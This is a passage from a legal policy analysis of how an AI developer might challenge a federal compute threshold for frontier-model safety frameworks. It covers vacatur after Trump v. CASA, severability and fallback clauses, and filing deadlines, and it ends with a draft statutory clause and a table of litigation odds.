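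An invalid appointment is a bigger problem than an invalid protection from removal. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a different official because the first judge's appointment was unconstitutional. If the Secretary appointed board members whom nobody supervised, the developer could probably get the threshold set aside without showing that the invalid appointments had affected it.

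### Setting aside a number after Trump v. CASA

If the developer wins, the court must decide whether the ruling helps anyone else. Under the APA, courts must "set aside" unlawful agency action. Judges have long taken this to mean that they may cancel a rule for everyone, which is called vacatur. When the government disputed this at a Supreme Court argument in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts replied that judges on his former court vacate rules "five times before breakfast", according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). The government thinks "set aside" means only that a court should disregard the rule when deciding the case before it.

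The Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) made the dispute more urgent. Several judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions, because courts in 1789, when Congress first defined their powers, generally gave relief only to the parties. An injunction may benefit other people only if the plaintiff can't get complete relief otherwise. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the APA allows courts to vacate rules for everyone.

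Lower courts have continued to vacate rules for everyone. Blank Rome's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* describes a December 2025 decision in which a Maine court blocked a federal drug payment program for hospitals that hadn't sued as well as those that had. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) adds that courts can also postpone a rule for everyone while a case is pending. Justice Kavanaugh has called the government's view "both novel and wrong", while Justices Gorsuch and Thomas accept it. Vacatur will probably survive, but *CASA* is a good reason not to be too confident.

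In the hypothetical case, vacatur would restore the 10^26 threshold for the whole industry. If the court could grant relief only to the plaintiff, a rival whose model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would still have to publish a framework, and the country would in effect have two thresholds. To get the same relief, the rival would have to sue too, or rely on a trade association's suit or a class action. Sohoni (2026) lists association suits and class actions among the routes that *CASA* left open, though according to Oyez, Justice Alito warned courts not to let them become loopholes.

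People who want a stricter threshold need vacatur even more. If the Secretary unlawfully raised the threshold and a company still covered by it sued over unfair competition, an order protecting only that company would be useless, because the increase doesn't require the company to do anything. Kavanaugh made this point about Corner Post, which paid debit card fees under a rule that regulated others.

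Courts can't use the APA to vacate a statute. If a court somehow found the threshold Congress approved unconstitutional, it could normally only stop officials from enforcing it against the developer. *CASA* therefore gives congressional approval another advantage over an agency rule.

A court may also find a rule unlawful but leave it in force while the agency fixes it. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), judges consider how serious the flaw is and how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. If the only flaw was that the Secretary failed to answer one comment, a court might keep the threshold at 3 × 10^25 for another year. The developer would then still have to pay for its framework despite winning the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice.

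### Clauses that limit the damage

Congress can limit what the government loses in a case like this, but each way of doing so costs developers something.

Under a severability clause, the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down one part. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, but an AI bill published by the Office of Sen. Blackburn has one. Courts usually try to save the rest of a statute even without a clause, as the lower court did in *Collins* when it struck down only the director's protection against removal. A developer that defeats one provision may therefore still have to meet its other duties. Severability also doesn't let a court that cancels a threshold of 3 × 10^25 replace it with 4 × 10^25.

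For an independent board, Congress may instead want a clause that ends the board's power to update if its members lose their protection from removal. The clause should take effect only after a final judgment. Otherwise, the developer could argue that the protection was void from the start, so the board never had any power and every earlier update is also invalid.

Congress should also specify which threshold applies after a court cancels an update. Vacatur normally revives the previous rule, but that threshold may be disputed if it was set using the same faulty method. Falling back to the most recent threshold that no court has set aside avoids this dispute, but it can hurt developers when the canceled update was an increase. Suppose the threshold rises from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, a developer releases a model between the two without a framework, and a court then cancels the increase. The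 statute should give the developer time to comply and protect it from penalties for the earlier release.

Sending all challenges to one court prevents conflicting rulings and stops challengers from picking a friendly judge. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to its emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington and allows 30 days to appeal, but it has no similar provision for thresholds. If it did, developers would lose their choice of court, and one bad decision would bind the whole industry unless the Supreme Court intervened.

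A short deadline would largely remove the uncertainty that *Corner Post* created. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that some challenges under the Clean Water Act must begin within 120 days of the agency's action. Congress would have to start the deadline at publication rather than injury, and expressly bar developers from challenging the threshold later as a defense. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts can normally reconsider an agency's reading of a statute in enforcement cases unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The FRONTIER Act expressly bars such later challenges to final emergency orders, but preserves constitutional claims.

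This deadline would be hardest on new companies. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court let the government prosecute meat sellers for violating wartime price rules. The sellers could no longer contest the rules' validity because they hadn't used a separate 60-day procedure. A startup that didn't exist when the Secretary published a threshold would have an even stronger complaint. Annual updates make the deadline fairer because companies can sue over the new threshold each January.

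A clause combining these ideas might read:

> "A person may challenge a threshold only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, within 60 days after its publication, and may not contest its validity in an enforcement case. If the court sets a threshold aside, the most recent threshold that no court has set aside applies after 90 days. No person is liable for conduct that complied with the published threshold at the time. This section does not bar a constitutional claim."

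The table gives the developer's estimated chance of getting the new number set aside on each claim. The estimates assume that clause B's wording also governs the board, that the formula is the sample version applied correctly, and that Congress amended the statute directly. The last column shows how confident one can be in them.

| Claim | Independent board | Agency rule | Statutory formula | Approval by Congress | Confidence |
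| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No standing, or wrong time (government's defense) | Developer can sue | Developer can sue | Developer can sue | Developer can sue the enforcing officials | High |
| Lacked power | Low | Low | Very low | None | Fairly high |
| Wrong procedure | Moderate if seats are empty, otherwise low | Low if the agency reopens comments | Very low | Almost none | Fairly high |
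| Poor reasoning or data | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Almost none | Medium |
| Too much power delegated | Low | Low | Very low | None | Fairly high |
| Major question | Low | Low | Very low | None | High for this cut, lower for later ones |
| Unlawfully protected official | Low, though the protection itself falls | None | None | None | Medium |
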